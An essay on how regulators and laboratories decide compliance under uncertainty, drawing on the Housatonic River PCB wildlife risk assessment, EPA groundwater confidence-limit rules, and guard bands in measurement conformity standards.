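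The assessors treated laboratory results below the detection limit in a similar way. They calculated the average once with these results set to zero and once with them set to the detection limit. If the second average was less than 1.3 times the first, they used half the detection limit. Otherwise they used a uniform distribution between the two averages in the Monte Carlo simulation and only the range in the bounds analysis.

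These bounds are less certain than they look. Each confidence limit has a 5% chance of missing the true mean, so a pair has a 10% chance of missing it. Moore lists fish, invertebrates, birds, mammals and amphibians as prey for mink. If the assessors calculated limits for all five from separate samples, at least one pair would miss its true mean in about 41% of such assessments (1 − 0.9⁵), although a miss for a minor prey would hardly change the curves.

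The Monte Carlo simulation used only the upper limit of 58.5. One reviewer objected that it should instead show the most likely distribution of exposure. Delong, Ferson and colleagues (2004) replied for EPA in *Responsiveness Summary to the Peer Review of the Ecological Risk Assessment* that the upper limit allows for the small sample and that agency guidance recommends it. I think most statisticians would say the reviewer had a point, since a single curve built this way mixes a description of the evidence with a precaution, while the pair of bounds keeps the two separate.

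### Low, high and "all other outcomes"

EPA sorted the results into three risk classes, using criteria from an earlier assessment of the Calcasieu Estuary in Louisiana. The criteria depended on what the assessors knew about a species.

| Information on effects | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Effects data for the species or a close substitute | under 20% probability of an effect of 10% or more | over 50% probability of an effect of 20% or more |
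| The same, for a threatened or endangered species | under 20% probability of an effect of 10% or more | over 50% probability of an effect of 10% or more |
| Only a range of toxic thresholds from other species | under 20% probability of exceeding the most sensitive species' threshold | over 20% probability of exceeding the most tolerant species' threshold |

Everything else was "intermediate". Moore's slides use that word in the definitions, but the chart for mink marks the borders of this middle class with "Indet.", and a chart for a Louisiana bayou has "Indeterminate Risk" in the same place. "Intermediate" suggests a moderate risk, and "indeterminate" suggests an unknown one.

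In its reply to the reviewers, EPA defines the intermediate class only as "all other outcomes", and its meaning varies between the rows of the table. Suppose the assessors knew for certain that a species had a 30% probability of an effect of 10% or more, and a 10% probability of an effect of 20% or more. Under the first row, the risk would be intermediate even though nothing was undecided. In the third row, intermediate means undecided. The species' threshold is unknown but presumably lies between those of the most sensitive and the most tolerant species, so the probability of exceeding it has an upper and a lower bound. The risk is intermediate when the permitted 20% falls between those bounds.

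The criteria also refer to "the probability" of an effect, as if there were only one. Suppose the lower risk curve gives a 15% probability of an effect of 10% or more, which is low, while the upper curve gives a 55% probability of an effect of 20% or more, which is high. EPA's reply contains no rule for such a case. "All other outcomes" could cover it, but then a species whose modelled risk is almost completely uncertain would get the same label as one with a well-understood moderate risk. EPA combined every modelled result with the other evidence, whether or not its bounds agreed.

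### Weighing surveys and feeding studies

For this step, EPA followed a weight-of-evidence method developed in Massachusetts. Assessors give each line of evidence a weight from low to high, according to its quality and relevance. They record whether it shows harm (yes, no or undetermined) and how much, then judge all the evidence together. The method has no formula for converting these entries into new probability bounds.

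Moore, in *Ecological Risk Assessment for Wildlife*, lists four lines of evidence for mink. The model indicated high risk, even if mink spend only a tenth of their time in the contaminated area. It got a moderate-to-high weight, as did EPA's field survey, which also pointed to serious harm. Bernstein and Chamberlain did another survey at GE's request. EPA gave it a moderate weight and recorded it as showing no harm.

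The feeding study got the highest weight. In *Dietary exposure of mink (Mustela vison) to fish from the Housatonic River* (2006), researchers fed farm-raised mink diets containing 0.22% to 3.54% river fish. According to Moore, a diet with about 1% contaminated fish was enough to reduce the survival of kits to six weeks by 20%, and jaw lesions became more common as the share of fish rose. Three of the four lines of evidence agreed, so the conclusion that mink were at high risk did not change.

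Other animals moved further from the model's result.

| Animals | Model | Field studies | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree swallows and robins | intermediate to high | no obvious harm to reproduction | low |
| Kingfishers and ospreys | high | no evidence of harm to kingfishers | intermediate to high for some species |
| Foxes and shrews | low to high | low risk in a small-mammal survey, intermediate in a shrew study | intermediate to high for some species in some areas |

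The swallow study ran for three years and compared three contaminated sites with three reference sites. The robin study lasted only one year, but it also compared birds inside and outside the contaminated floodplain. Together, the two studies outweighed the model, which had moderate weight.

The kingfisher study also had more weight than the model, yet it did not bring the class down to low, so the weights alone cannot explain the different outcomes. A more likely explanation is that the study covered only nine burrows in one year, all in the contaminated area, and that the final class also had to cover ospreys, for which Moore lists no field study.

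The published version, *Ecological risk assessment for mink and short-tailed shrew exposed to PCBs* (2016), kept the risk rating for mink at high and rated the risk to the shrew as intermediate.

### What the reviewers disputed

All seven reviewers commented on how EPA weighed the evidence. Most thought it gave some of GE's field studies too much weight, but some reviewers wanted field studies, including GE's, to count for more against the model. EPA's *Rest of River*, an index of project documents, shows that GE had conducted the robin and kingfisher studies as well as its mink survey, so the company facing the cleanup had supplied part of the evidence on whether a cleanup was needed. EPA promised to reconsider the weights and explain them better.

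Four reviewers thought the assessors had given the fish field studies too little weight. Delong and colleagues answered that those studies had no reference areas and could detect only gross effects on the population. They added that the assessors had still given the studies significant consideration, and that the overall conclusion would otherwise have been closer to "moderate/high".

Reviewers also found the scoring ambiguous. An entry of "no evidence" of harm with a "low" magnitude could mean either that a study could have detected slight harm and found none, or that it might have missed slight harm. EPA warned against reading too much into a negative result. It cited an analysis of 24 sets of toxicity data, in which 77% of the doses reported as having no observed adverse effect were higher than the dose at which a fitted curve predicted a 10% effect. EPA kept the usual 5% standard for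 statistical significance, but said it would also consider effects that did not meet it.

EPA's reply lists some reasons why a survey can find plenty of animals in a contaminated area. The species may be hardier than the one tested in the laboratory. Animals from cleaner areas may be replacing those that die, or the survivors may have become tolerant, and EPA counts both as signs of risk. Or the survey may have been too weak to find a difference.

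In *Housatonic River Rest of River Ecological Risk Assessment Review Panel Comment Submission*, one of the seven reviews, Forbes (2004) recommended redefining the assessment endpoints, which state what the assessment is meant to protect. The new definitions would fit EPA's general practice better and reflect the protection goals more accurately. In *Comments of the General Electric Company*, Silfer and Jenkins (2004) disputed how EPA had interpreted the study data.

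Five reviewers commented on the risk classes, asking for clearer estimates and descriptions. EPA kept the wildlife criteria unchanged, agreed to develop matching ones for aquatic animals, and promised to avoid "value-laden or undefined terms".

EPA also explained when it went on from individual animals to study effects on whole populations. It did not do so when the risk to individuals was clearly low, as for tree swallows, or clearly high, as for mink. When the risk was intermediate, it did so if suitable methods existed, as for amphibians. It had no such methods for many of the birds, so the analysis ended without that step.

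### From risk class to cleanup

Delong, Ferson and colleagues (2005), in *Responsiveness Summary to Public Comments on New Information*, declared the revised assessment final in March 2005. For the river further downstream, the assessors had compared measured concentrations with thresholds they had derived. Some thresholds involved a good deal of judgment. For trout, they divided the threshold for warm-water fish, 55 mg of PCBs per kilogram of fish, by 4 in case trout are more sensitive, which gave 14 mg.

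The cleanup decision took much longer. EPA's *Rest of River of the GE-Pittsfield/Housatonic River Site* gives the dates. EPA conditionally approved GE's proposed cleanup goals in 2006, proposed a cleanup in 2014 and issued a permit for it in 2016. Five parties, including GE, appealed. In January 2018 EPA's appeals board rejected every challenge to the extent of the cleanup but sent back two other issues, including where to put the contaminated material. EPA issued a revised permit in 2020, which a federal court upheld. The appeals ended in October 2023, twenty years after the first wildlife assessment. Besides the risk classes, EPA's inputs included a human health assessment and a model of how PCBs move through the river.

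### When a result widens the range

On the Housatonic, extra evidence confirmed one class and lowered another. More evidence may not settle every undecided case, because a new result can also widen the range of probabilities. Sometimes the range widens whatever the result is, which statisticians call dilation. In a 1993 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman imagined a patient who has a 1/2 probability of having a fatal disease and is about to have a blood test. Whatever the test result, the probability of disease will then range from 0 to 1.

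A milder example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of the ponds in a district exceed a PCB limit, and that the rule permits a probability of at most 12% for any one pond. A pond picked at random therefore complies. An inspector applies a quick test that reads "over" or "under". The test is right equally often for clean and contaminated ponds, but its accuracy q is known only to be between 40% and 80%. (Below 50%, the test is wrong more often than right, perhaps because something common in clean ponds sets it off.) After a reading of "over", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)) that the pond exceeds the limit. For "under", q and 1 − q change places.

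| Accuracy of the test | Probability after "over" | Probability after "under" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.03 |

After a reading of "over", the probability lies between 0.07 and 0.31, and after "under", between 0.03 and 0.14. Both ranges include 0.12, so the pond goes from comply to undecided on either reading. For any known accuracy other than 50%, one reading raises the probability and the other lowers it, but the inspector doesn't know which one raises it.

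Knowing the test's accuracy more precisely would solve the problem. If a validation study showed that it was at least 60%, a result of "over" would give 0.14 to 0.31 and the verdict would be "violate", while a result of "under" would give 0.03 to 0.07 and the verdict would be "comply".

In *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, Obradović and Ziegler (2026) show that dilation can occur when doctors follow standard medical guidance and update the probability of illness for every error rate the evidence allows. They prove that a test causes dilation exactly when the study of its performance leaves open whether the test is informative at all. A doctor who judges each treatment by its worst case then never gains by updating on the result, and loses by it for at least one result.

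Obradović and Ziegler's main example is chest scans for COVID-19. An influential early study found that scans were positive for 96.5% of the patients with a positive swab test, and recommended scans for detecting the disease. Scans were negative for only about 26% of the patients with a negative swab. Swabs miss some infections, and Obradović and Ziegler find that if they miss 10%, the data are consistent with dilation.

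That finding rests on the cautious assumption that the errors of scans and swabs could depend on each other in any way. A calculation from the study's figures shows that the scans would be uninformative only if they caught 96.5% of the infections that swabs found but about 7% of those that swabs missed. Such a large gap seems unlikely, but the study could not rule it out. Scanning more patients would not help, because the problem is the swab used as the reference. Dilation caused only by a small sample, by contrast, may disappear as the sample grows.

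A field survey can raise the same difficulty when nobody knows how reliably it detects harm. If the survey is at worst uninformative, a finding of no harm can lower the probability of harm or leave it unchanged. In the pond example, an accuracy between 50% and 80% would give a probability of 0.03 to 0.10 after an "under" result, so the lower end drops and the upper end stays. That would fit the kingfishers, whose group went from "high" to "intermediate to high", although EPA made no such calculation. A survey could even mislead if animals from cleaner areas replace the dead ones.

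It therefore helps to know what a study could have detected before deciding how much weight to give it. Two reviewers asked EPA for more of this kind of analysis for the invertebrates that live in the river bed. EPA agreed to report the smallest difference that each of its toxicity tests on these animals could have shown to be statistically significant.

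## Contaminated groundwater: keeping the current status until the data decide

On the Housatonic, EPA settled doubtful cases by judging several kinds of evidence together. For groundwater near a landfill, regulators often have only a few samples from each well every year. The agency published its Unified Guidance on groundwater statistics in March 2009. The guidance's default rule for such cases is that a site keeps its current legal status while the samples are inconclusive.

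### A presumption that reverses

The rule belongs to a monitoring programme under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main US law on hazardous waste. The site owner first compares the groundwater with clean "background" water. If levels rise significantly above background, compliance monitoring begins, and the owner compares each contaminant with a fixed standard, often the legal limit for drinking water. If a contaminant significantly exceeds its standard, cleanup follows.

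For the last two stages, EPA recommends confidence limits, which, unlike probability bounds, miss the truth at a stated rate. They usually enclose the mean concentration in a well, so the range is in parts per billion and the analyst compares it directly with the value limit. For n samples with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the limits are

- lower limit = x̄ − t × s/√n
- upper limit = x̄ + t × s/√n

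The factor t comes from a statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of samples.

| Range between the two limits | Site in compliance monitoring | Site under cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| wholly above the standard | cleanup begins | cleanup continues |
| includes the standard | no cleanup | cleanup continues |
| wholly below the standard | no cleanup | cleanup can end |

The site's history matters only in the middle row. Until a breach is established, the regulator has to show that the lower limit is above the standard, and after that the owner has to show that the upper limit is below it.

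EPA inferred this reversal from the wording of the regulations and from statistical principles. It gives two reasons for initially presuming that a site complies. Standards for different chemicals vary by orders of magnitude, so a rise above background is little indication of whether a contaminant exceeds its standard. Cleanup is also expensive and difficult, so EPA wants positive evidence before ordering it. Once a breach is confirmed, it worries mainly that someone will declare the cleanup a success too early.

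EPA accepts that other programmes may start from the opposite presumption. An agency screening many sites where earlier tests found raised levels can treat every site as contaminated and require a low upper limit from the beginning. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Applying Statistical Methods for Assessment and Corrective Action* (2016), from a private standards organisation, follows EPA's two-stage rule.

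### Three wells with aldicarb

EPA's *Compliance/Assessment and Corrective Action Tests* (2009), the part of the guidance with the detailed methods, includes an example with the pesticide aldicarb. It uses a standard of 7 parts per billion (ppb) and four monthly samples from each of three wells. EPA calculates only the lower 95% limits. The other limits in this table follow from the same formula.

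| Well | Readings (ppb) | Mean | Standard deviation | Limits at 95% | Limits at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9, 29.6, 18.7, 24.2 | 23.10 | 4.93 | 17.30 and 28.90 | 11.91 and 34.29 |
| 2 | 23.7, 21.9, 26.9, 26.1 | 24.65 | 2.28 | 21.97 and 27.33 | 19.47 and 29.83 |
| 3 | 5.6, 3.3, 2.3, 6.9 | 4.52 | 2.10 | 2.05 and 6.99 | below 0 and 9.29 |

Wells 1 and 2 violate the standard at either confidence level. For well 3, EPA concludes that there is not enough evidence of a breach, so the well keeps its current status if the site is in compliance monitoring.

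If well 3 were already under cleanup, its status would depend on the upper limit. At 95%, the upper limit is 6.99 ppb, less than 0.01 ppb below the regulatory limit, so the owner could ask for release. If the April reading had been 7.0 ppb instead of 6.9, the upper limit would have been 7.07 ppb and the cleanup would have continued.

At 99%, normally the highest confidence level that the federal rules allow for a single test, well 3 is undecided. The same four readings would then keep one site out of cleanup and another one in it. (A lower limit below zero is physically impossible. It arises because the formula assumes a bell curve, which has no lower end.)

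### Two samples, four or eight

EPA gives the values of t at 99% confidence for two, four and eight samples. The next table applies them to wells with well 3's standard deviation of 2.10 ppb and the same 7 ppb standard.

| Samples | t | Distance from the mean to each limit | Sample mean that shows a breach | Sample mean that ends a cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.82 | 47.3 | above 54.3 | none |
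| 4 | 4.54 | 4.8 | above 11.8 | below 2.2 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 2.2 | above 9.2 | below 4.8 |

With two samples, a site would stay out of cleanup even if its average reading were seven times the standard. A site already under cleanup could not be released even if the two samples averaged close to zero. With eight samples and the same mean as before, well 3 would have an upper limit of 6.75, low enough for release.

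More samples narrow the range in two ways. The average of many readings varies less than the average of a few, which is why the formula divides by √n. The estimate of the standard deviation also becomes more precise, which lowers t. Going from two samples to four narrows the range tenfold, mostly because of t.

EPA advises against calculating these limits from fewer than four samples per well and prefers eight or more. But groundwater moves slowly, and samples taken too close together partly measure the same water. At many sites, EPA says, owners should not sample more often than once a quarter. Eight samples then take two years. (The aldicarb example uses monthly samples, which would be too frequent at such sites.)

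### What each side gains from data

Few samples give a wide range, which rarely lies wholly above or wholly below the standard. This helps a suspected polluter but hurts an owner trying to show that a cleanup has worked. Gansecki (2009), in *EPA Responsive Summary to Peer Review and Other Major Comments*, acknowledges that regulators and owners have conflicting concerns. Regulators worry more about missing a breach during compliance monitoring and about falsely declaring success during cleanup. Owners are likely to worry more about being wrongly found in breach in the first case and about a successful cleanup going unrecognized in the second.

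Permits usually fix the sampling schedule in advance, so owners cannot choose to take fewer samples. However, the federal minimum became looser in 2006, when EPA removed an explicit requirement for at least four samples per well in each evaluation period.

Another of EPA's examples shows how much a high confidence level can help a suspected polluter. Vinyl chloride averages 8.0 ppb in four samples from one well and 9.9 ppb in four from another, against a standard of 5 ppb. At 99% confidence the lower limits are 2.9 and 4.3 ppb, so neither well counts as in breach, although the second average is almost twice the standard.

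EPA's answer is to start from statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real breach. The regulator might require an 80% chance of detecting a true mean of twice the standard, and then accept whatever rate of false alarms this entails. For four samples, EPA's table gives a false alarm rate of 16.3%, which means a confidence level of only 83.7%. The lower limits rise to 6.7 and 8.5, and both wells are in breach. By the same formula, a test at 99% confidence would detect a doubling only about 14% of the time. (These figures assume that the standard deviation is as large as the standard itself.)

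If the regulator fixes the power, sparse data raise the suspected polluter's risk of a false alarm. Eight samples would cut that risk to 4.6% and twelve to 1.3%, so an owner who is confident that the water is clean now has a reason to sample more. But when readings vary a lot, a small sample may not reach the required power at any reasonable false alarm rate. EPA suggests that regulators accept a false alarm rate of at most 20%.

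A very high reading can also protect a polluter, by making the average less certain. Suppose four samples contain 9, 9.5, 10 and 10.5 ppb, and the standard is 7 ppb. The lower limit at 95% is 9.0, which shows a clear breach. If the last reading is 30 instead, the mean rises to 14.6, but the standard deviation rises so much that the lower limit drops to 2.6 and no longer shows a breach. EPA tells analysts to check for outliers and for a poor fit to the bell curve before using the formula, and its recommended check would flag these four readings. An analyst who skips that step could clear the well.

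During cleanup, the regulator fixes the risk of a false release, for which EPA suggests 5% or 10%, and the owner must collect enough samples. In an EPA example, the standard deviation is 60% of the mean. If the cleanup has reduced the true mean to three-quarters of the standard, the owner needs 16 samples for an 80% chance of showing that the mean is below the standard, at a 10% risk of false release. At one sample a quarter, that takes four years. If the true mean is half the standard, the owner needs only about four samples, so cleaning the water more thoroughly can shorten the wait.

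Extra samples help only if they reflect the water's current condition. In another example, EPA looks at electrical conductance, a rough measure of dissolved salts, in a well with a cleanup standard of 1,000 units. The first four readings fell steeply, and later ones levelled off at around 500. The upper limit from the first eight readings is 1,328, so the cleanup would continue. Without the first four, the limit is 515 and the cleanup could end, even though the calculation uses half as many samples. EPA recommends dropping readings from before such a shift, or fitting a trend line with its own confidence limits if the concentration is still changing.

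### The charge of endless cleanup

In 1994, the statistician Robert Gibbons made the best-known complaint about strict limits and small samples. *Remedial Design and Remedial Action* (2008), a chapter in a US Army Corps of Engineers manual, repeats his warning that owners could face "never-ending corrective action". He was criticizing an older test that used an upper tolerance limit, a value chosen to be above 95% of all concentrations in the well with 95% confidence. With four samples, that limit is about five standard deviations above the mean.

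Well 3 shows why he objected. All four of its readings are below 7 ppb, but its upper tolerance limit would be about 15 ppb. The upper confidence limit on the mean is only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean at 95% confidence and 2.3 at 99%. His objection is therefore much weaker against the 2009 rule, although the 99% result for well 3 shows that it still has some force.

EPA dropped the tolerance test for compliance monitoring because it produced too many false findings of violation, and Gansecki reports that Gibbons welcomed the change. EPA also recommends that owners add new samples to the old ones, as long as conditions are stable, and recalculate the limits after every one or two measurements. The range for an undecided site then narrows over time.

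Repeated testing raises the overall risk of a false release above the 5% for a single test, because each recalculation is another chance for an unlucky run of low readings to end a cleanup too early. William Huber, one of three expert reviewers of the 2004 draft, wanted EPA to consider such sequential effects when sites move into cleanup. Gansecki replied that overall error rates were too complex for general guidance, since the number of exceedances differs between sites and changes over a site's lifetime.

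Some of the delay is not caused by statistics. *Project Life Cycle Stages*, from ITRC, a council of US state regulators, uses the same upper-limit rule for closing a site and notes that many sites will need decades or more to meet groundwater standards.

### Choosing what to measure against the standard

How hard it is to end a cleanup also depends on whether the standard applies to the mean or to another measure of concentration. EPA bases many drinking water limits on a lifetime of drinking two litres a day, and it considers the mean a natural choice for those limits. But even a short exposure to nitrate can deprive an infant of oxygen. For such contaminants the regulator may want to limit how often the concentration exceeds the standard, which means setting a permitted exceedance probability.

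Showing that exceedances are rare takes many more samples. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, an owner needs 59 samples, all below the standard, to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of concentrations exceed it. At one sample a quarter, that takes almost 15 years. The most lenient requirement in EPA's suggested range, at most 20% exceedances with 90% confidence, takes 11 samples below the standard, or less than three years.

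A regulator can also make release easier by using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. In EPA's benzene example, the standard is 5 ppb, and seven of the eight readings are below 2 ppb, but the other is 16.1. The upper limit on the geometric mean is about 2.8 ppb, low enough to end the cleanup. With the simple formula for the ordinary mean, the upper limit is about 6.5 ppb, so the cleanup would continue. The formula the Housatonic assessors used for fish is designed for skewed data like these, but EPA warns that it can produce upper limits that are far too high when readings vary widely.

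Huber questioned the use of the geometric mean. His doubt seems justified where harm depends on the total amount of contaminant a person drinks over the years, because the one high reading adds more to that total than the other seven combined. EPA requires the regulator to approve the choice of mean and says everyone involved should understand how the two differ.

Michigan objected to using the lower limit on the mean to test compliance. Gansecki partly agreed and left the choice of measure to the states. EPA has no single national definition of how to compare samples with drinking water limits. It advises each programme to choose one measure for all its sites, and it presumes that the same measure will be used for both monitoring and cleanup. Otherwise a site could enter cleanup under one reading of the standard and have to meet a stricter one to leave.

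### Is the guidance still in force?

The guidance was never binding. When Wisconsin asked for confirmation that it was only advisory, Gansecki pointed to its opening disclaimer, which says that other methods may be equally valid. The binding requirements are in the regulations and each site's permit, so the default rule has legal force only where a regulator has written it into a permit or order.

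EPA keeps the 2009 guidance in its web archive, on a page called *Groundwater Monitoring Statistics*. EPA presents it there, with corrections from August 2010, as the replacement for texts from 1989 and 1992. The page has no notice that the guidance has been withdrawn or replaced.

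## Laboratory results near a limit: setting a safety margin in advance

The groundwater rules compare a standard with the average of several samples, but a testing laboratory must often decide from a single reading whether a batch of steel or a sample of meat meets its limit. The laboratory uses a decision rule, set in advance, for how the uncertainty of a reading affects the verdict.

The simplest rule compares the reading directly with the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide written by eight international bodies and known to laboratories as JCGM 106, calls this "simple acceptance". If a reading falls exactly on the limit, either verdict has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

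Other rules add a guard band, a margin between the limit and the reading at which the verdict changes. Its width is usually a multiple of the standard uncertainty u, the standard deviation of the values the true quantity might have, given the reading. A guard band inside the limit makes it harder to pass, and one outside makes it harder to fail.

Chemists borrowed the idea from engineers. Williams (2008), in *Principles of the EURACHEM/CITAC guide "Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment"*, recalls that his working group found plenty of advice on decision rules for electrical and mechanical products and was surprised that it also suited chemical analysis. The current edition of the group's guide is *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), from Eurachem, a European network for the quality of chemical measurements.

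### A rejected alloy and an accepted residue

*Use of uncertainty in compliance* (2026), Eurachem's leaflet on the guide, works through one example of each kind of margin. In the first, a customer orders steel that must contain 16.0% to 18.0% nickel. The standard uncertainty, including both sampling and chemical analysis, is 0.1 percentage points. The rule requires about 95% confidence that an accepted batch is within the range.

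On a bell curve, 95% of the probability lies above a point 1.64 standard deviations below the centre. The guard band is therefore 1.64 × 0.1, which Eurachem rounds up to 0.17. After further rounding, the laboratory accepts readings from 16.2% to 17.8%. This batch measured 16.1%, so the laboratory rejects it, although the same bell curve gives an 84% probability that the batch contains enough nickel.

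The second example is a banned substance with a limit of 2 nanograms per gram (ng/g) and a standard uncertainty of 35%. Here the laboratory declares a violation only if the probability of exceeding the limit is at least 95%. Because the uncertainty is so large, Eurachem uses a lognormal distribution. If the logarithm of the concentration has a standard deviation of 0.35, the reading that shows a violation is

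2 × exp(1.645 × 0.35) = 3.56 ng/g

or 3.6 after rounding. A sample that reads 3.3 ng/g therefore counts as compliant, although by the same calculation it has a 92% probability of exceeding the limit.

Neither reading shows compliance or violation at 95% confidence. Such undecided results count as failures under the rule for steel and as passes under the rule for the banned substance.

The second verdict also depends on the assumed distribution. With a bell curve and an uncertainty of 35% of the limit, or 0.7 ng/g, Eurachem's threshold drops to 3.2 ng/g, and the sample measured at 3.3 ng/g is in violation. An example in OIML's guide suggests a third threshold. Police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, and their radar has an uncertainty of 2%. The guide takes the 2% as a share of the measured speed, not of the limit, which gives a threshold of 107 km/h. This choice changes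 the radar threshold by less than half a kilometre per hour, but it raises the threshold for the banned substance from 3.2 ng/g to 2 / (1 − 1.645 × 0.35), or 4.7 ng/g.

### Trading one error for the other

The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that meets it. Each is named after the party that the error usually harms. Two batches of steel show how the guard band affects both risks. One contains 15.9% nickel, which is slightly too little, and the other contains 16.1%, which is enough.

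| Lowest reading accepted | Chance of accepting the 15.9% batch | Chance of rejecting the 16.1% batch |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 16.0% (simple acceptance) | 16% | 16% |
| 16.2% | 0.1% | 84% |

Moving the margin lowers one risk but raises the other, while reducing the measurement uncertainty can lower both. If the laboratory halved its uncertainty to 0.05 points and used simple acceptance, each risk would drop from 16% to about 2%.

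OIML's guide calls the choice of margin a business or policy decision. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists several margins as multiples of the expanded uncertainty U, which is usually 2u. For any accepted item, a margin of 3U keeps the risk of false acceptance below one in a million, and a margin of U keeps it below 2.5%.

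A laboratory can also limit the average risk over many items, which allows a much smaller margin. Suppose an instrument's error may be at most 10 units in either direction, and U is 3. With a margin of U, the laboratory accepts measured errors up to 7. ILAC gives a formula for keeping the average risk of false acceptance at or below 2%, which puts the acceptance limit at √(10² − 3²), or about 9.5. An instrument with a measured error exactly at that limit has a 38% chance of being outside its tolerance. The average risk stays low only because most instruments have errors far from the limit.

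### Uncertainty counts against whoever must prove the claim

A supplier and a customer will want different margins. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for machined parts and measuring equipment, sets a default for when they have not agreed on one. India adopted the 2017 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). Under the standard, uncertainty counts against the party trying to prove something. A supplier trying to prove that a part conforms, or a customer trying to prove that it does not, must show it with 95% probability, which normally requires a guard band of 1.65u.

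Under this rule, the supplier in the nickel example would need a reading of at least about 16.2% to show that the batch complies, and the customer would need one of about 15.8% or less to send it back. The standard calls the range between these readings the "uncertainty zone". At a reading of 16.0%, the batch would fail if the supplier had to prove that it complied, but pass if the customer had to prove that it didn't.

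In groundwater monitoring, the site's legal status determines who has to prove the case, and a suspected polluter can benefit from poor data. Under ISO 14253-1, the party that measures is at a disadvantage if the measurement is poor. A supplier whose uncertainty was 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1 would need a reading between 16.5% and 17.5% to prove that a batch conformed. At an uncertainty of 0.51 points, only a reading of exactly 17.0% would be enough, and at any higher uncertainty no reading would be.

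Under this rule, a reseller who buys the steel and measures 16.0% cannot prove to the next customer that it conforms or to the supplier that it doesn't. The standard suggests that resellers pass on the supplier's own proof of conformity.

The two earlier editions used a margin of 2u. The 2017 edition reduced it because the old margin gave more than 95% protection in most cases and made production needlessly expensive.

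### Agreeing on the rule, and conditional verdicts

A reading can pass with one guard band and fail with another, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement. This prevents either side from choosing a margin to suit the result, which is also why the weight is fixed early in the drinking water example. ISO/IEC 17025, the accreditation standard for laboratories, also requires the report to name the rule, unless the specification already contains it.

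ILAC says that the recipient of a verdict bears the risk of error, because the recipient specifies the decision rule. That works for a company buying steel, but less well for a factory that orders tests of its own waste water, since the people downstream bear part of the risk and have no say in the contract. Where the law prescribes a decision rule, laboratories must follow it.

A rule may also have more than two verdicts. ILAC describes one with four, using a margin of U on both sides of the limit. For the lower nickel limit, where U is 0.2 points, they are:

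| Reading | Verdict | Largest chance that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| above 16.2% | pass | 2.5% |
| 16.0% to 16.2% | conditional pass | 50% |
| 15.8% to 16.0% | conditional fail | 50% |
| below 15.8% | fail | 2.5% |

The rejected batch, at 16.1%, would get a conditional pass. ILAC attaches no condition to this verdict, such as a second test, despite its name. The customer learns from the two middle verdicts that the result is undecided and which side of the limit the measurement fell on, but still has to decide whether to use the steel.

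Hibbert (2001), in *Compliance of analytical results with regulatory or specification limits*, suggests that reporting the probability of being over the limit may be more useful than stating whether that probability is above or below an arbitrary figure such as 95%. For the two examples, a laboratory could report an 84% chance that the steel has enough nickel and a 92% chance that the sample contains too much of the banned substance. I think this is more informative than "conditional pass", but it leaves the decision to the customer.

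### When the uncertainty is itself poorly known

A guard band of 1.65u gives 95% protection only if u is correct. Laboratories often estimate the spread from a few measurements, which can reveal little about it, as a recent study of workplace air shows.

Osan (2026), in *Precision follows the decision*, took sample sizes from 1,207 exposure assessments in a public archive of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The median assessment had 8 air samples. He applied a European test, EN 689, which a workplace passes if the samples show with 70% confidence that at most 5% of exposures exceed the limit. For each sample size, he set the exposure limit so that the estimated probability of passing a future test was 0.85. He then calculated a 95% interval for the true probability, which ran from 0.08 to 1.00 for a typical assessment.

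Only the sample sizes come from the archive, so these are not 1,207 actual verdicts. The 0.85 is the same for every case by design. It is the probability of passing the test, which is different from the probability that the workplace is safe.

The interval is so wide mainly because eight samples are too few to estimate precisely how much exposures vary. The true standard deviation of the log exposures could be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate. Whether a workplace passes depends on how many standard deviations lie between its average and the limit, so this threefold range makes a large difference.

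Larger samples hardly narrowed the interval in this study. With 25 to 60 samples, it still ran from about 0.13 to 1.00. Osan had assumed that the future test would also use the larger number of samples. A larger test separates good workplaces from bad ones more sharply, so a small error in the estimated spread changes the probability of passing by more, which almost cancels the benefit of the extra data. If the test stays at ten samples and only the data behind the estimate grow, the interval narrows. In a simpler model with a known spread, its width falls from 0.82 with 10 samples to 0.46 with 40 and 0.21 with 200.

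The problem is much smaller far from a limit. Osan also examined 98 published batches of medicine, using a test of whether each tablet contains the right dose. The median width of the interval was below 0.001 for the 76 batches with an estimated probability of passing above 0.99, but 0.77 for the 12 batches with an estimate between 0.20 and 0.99. Still, a reassuring estimate can be wrong. One batch had an estimated failure probability of 0.33%, but the evidence was also consistent with 69%.

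Guard bands matter only near a limit, which is also where a poorly known spread is most likely to cause a wrong decision. A guard band covers measurement error, however, while the spread in workplace air comes largely from real differences between workers and days. Laboratory measurements are also easier to repeat than working days. But estimating a spread from a few readings is equally difficult in both cases.

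OIML's guide gives the example of nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory measures ten prepared samples and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. To allow for the small number of samples, it uses a factor of 1.83 instead of 1.645, which widens the guard band from 0.33 to 0.37. A reading of 2.37 or more makes an animal suspect.

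The larger factor gives 95% protection on average over many such laboratories, but the protection varies from one laboratory to another. With ten samples, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.37. The guard band would then give 99.6% protection against a false suspicion at the lower value and 84% at the higher. With thirty samples and the factor for that sample size, protection would range from about 90% to 98%.

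A cautious laboratory could base the guard band on the highest plausible standard deviation, which would raise the threshold to 2.60. That would protect more farmers from false suspicion, but it would also let more treated animals through. In this example a suspect result only leads to a confirmatory test, so the higher threshold may not be worth it.

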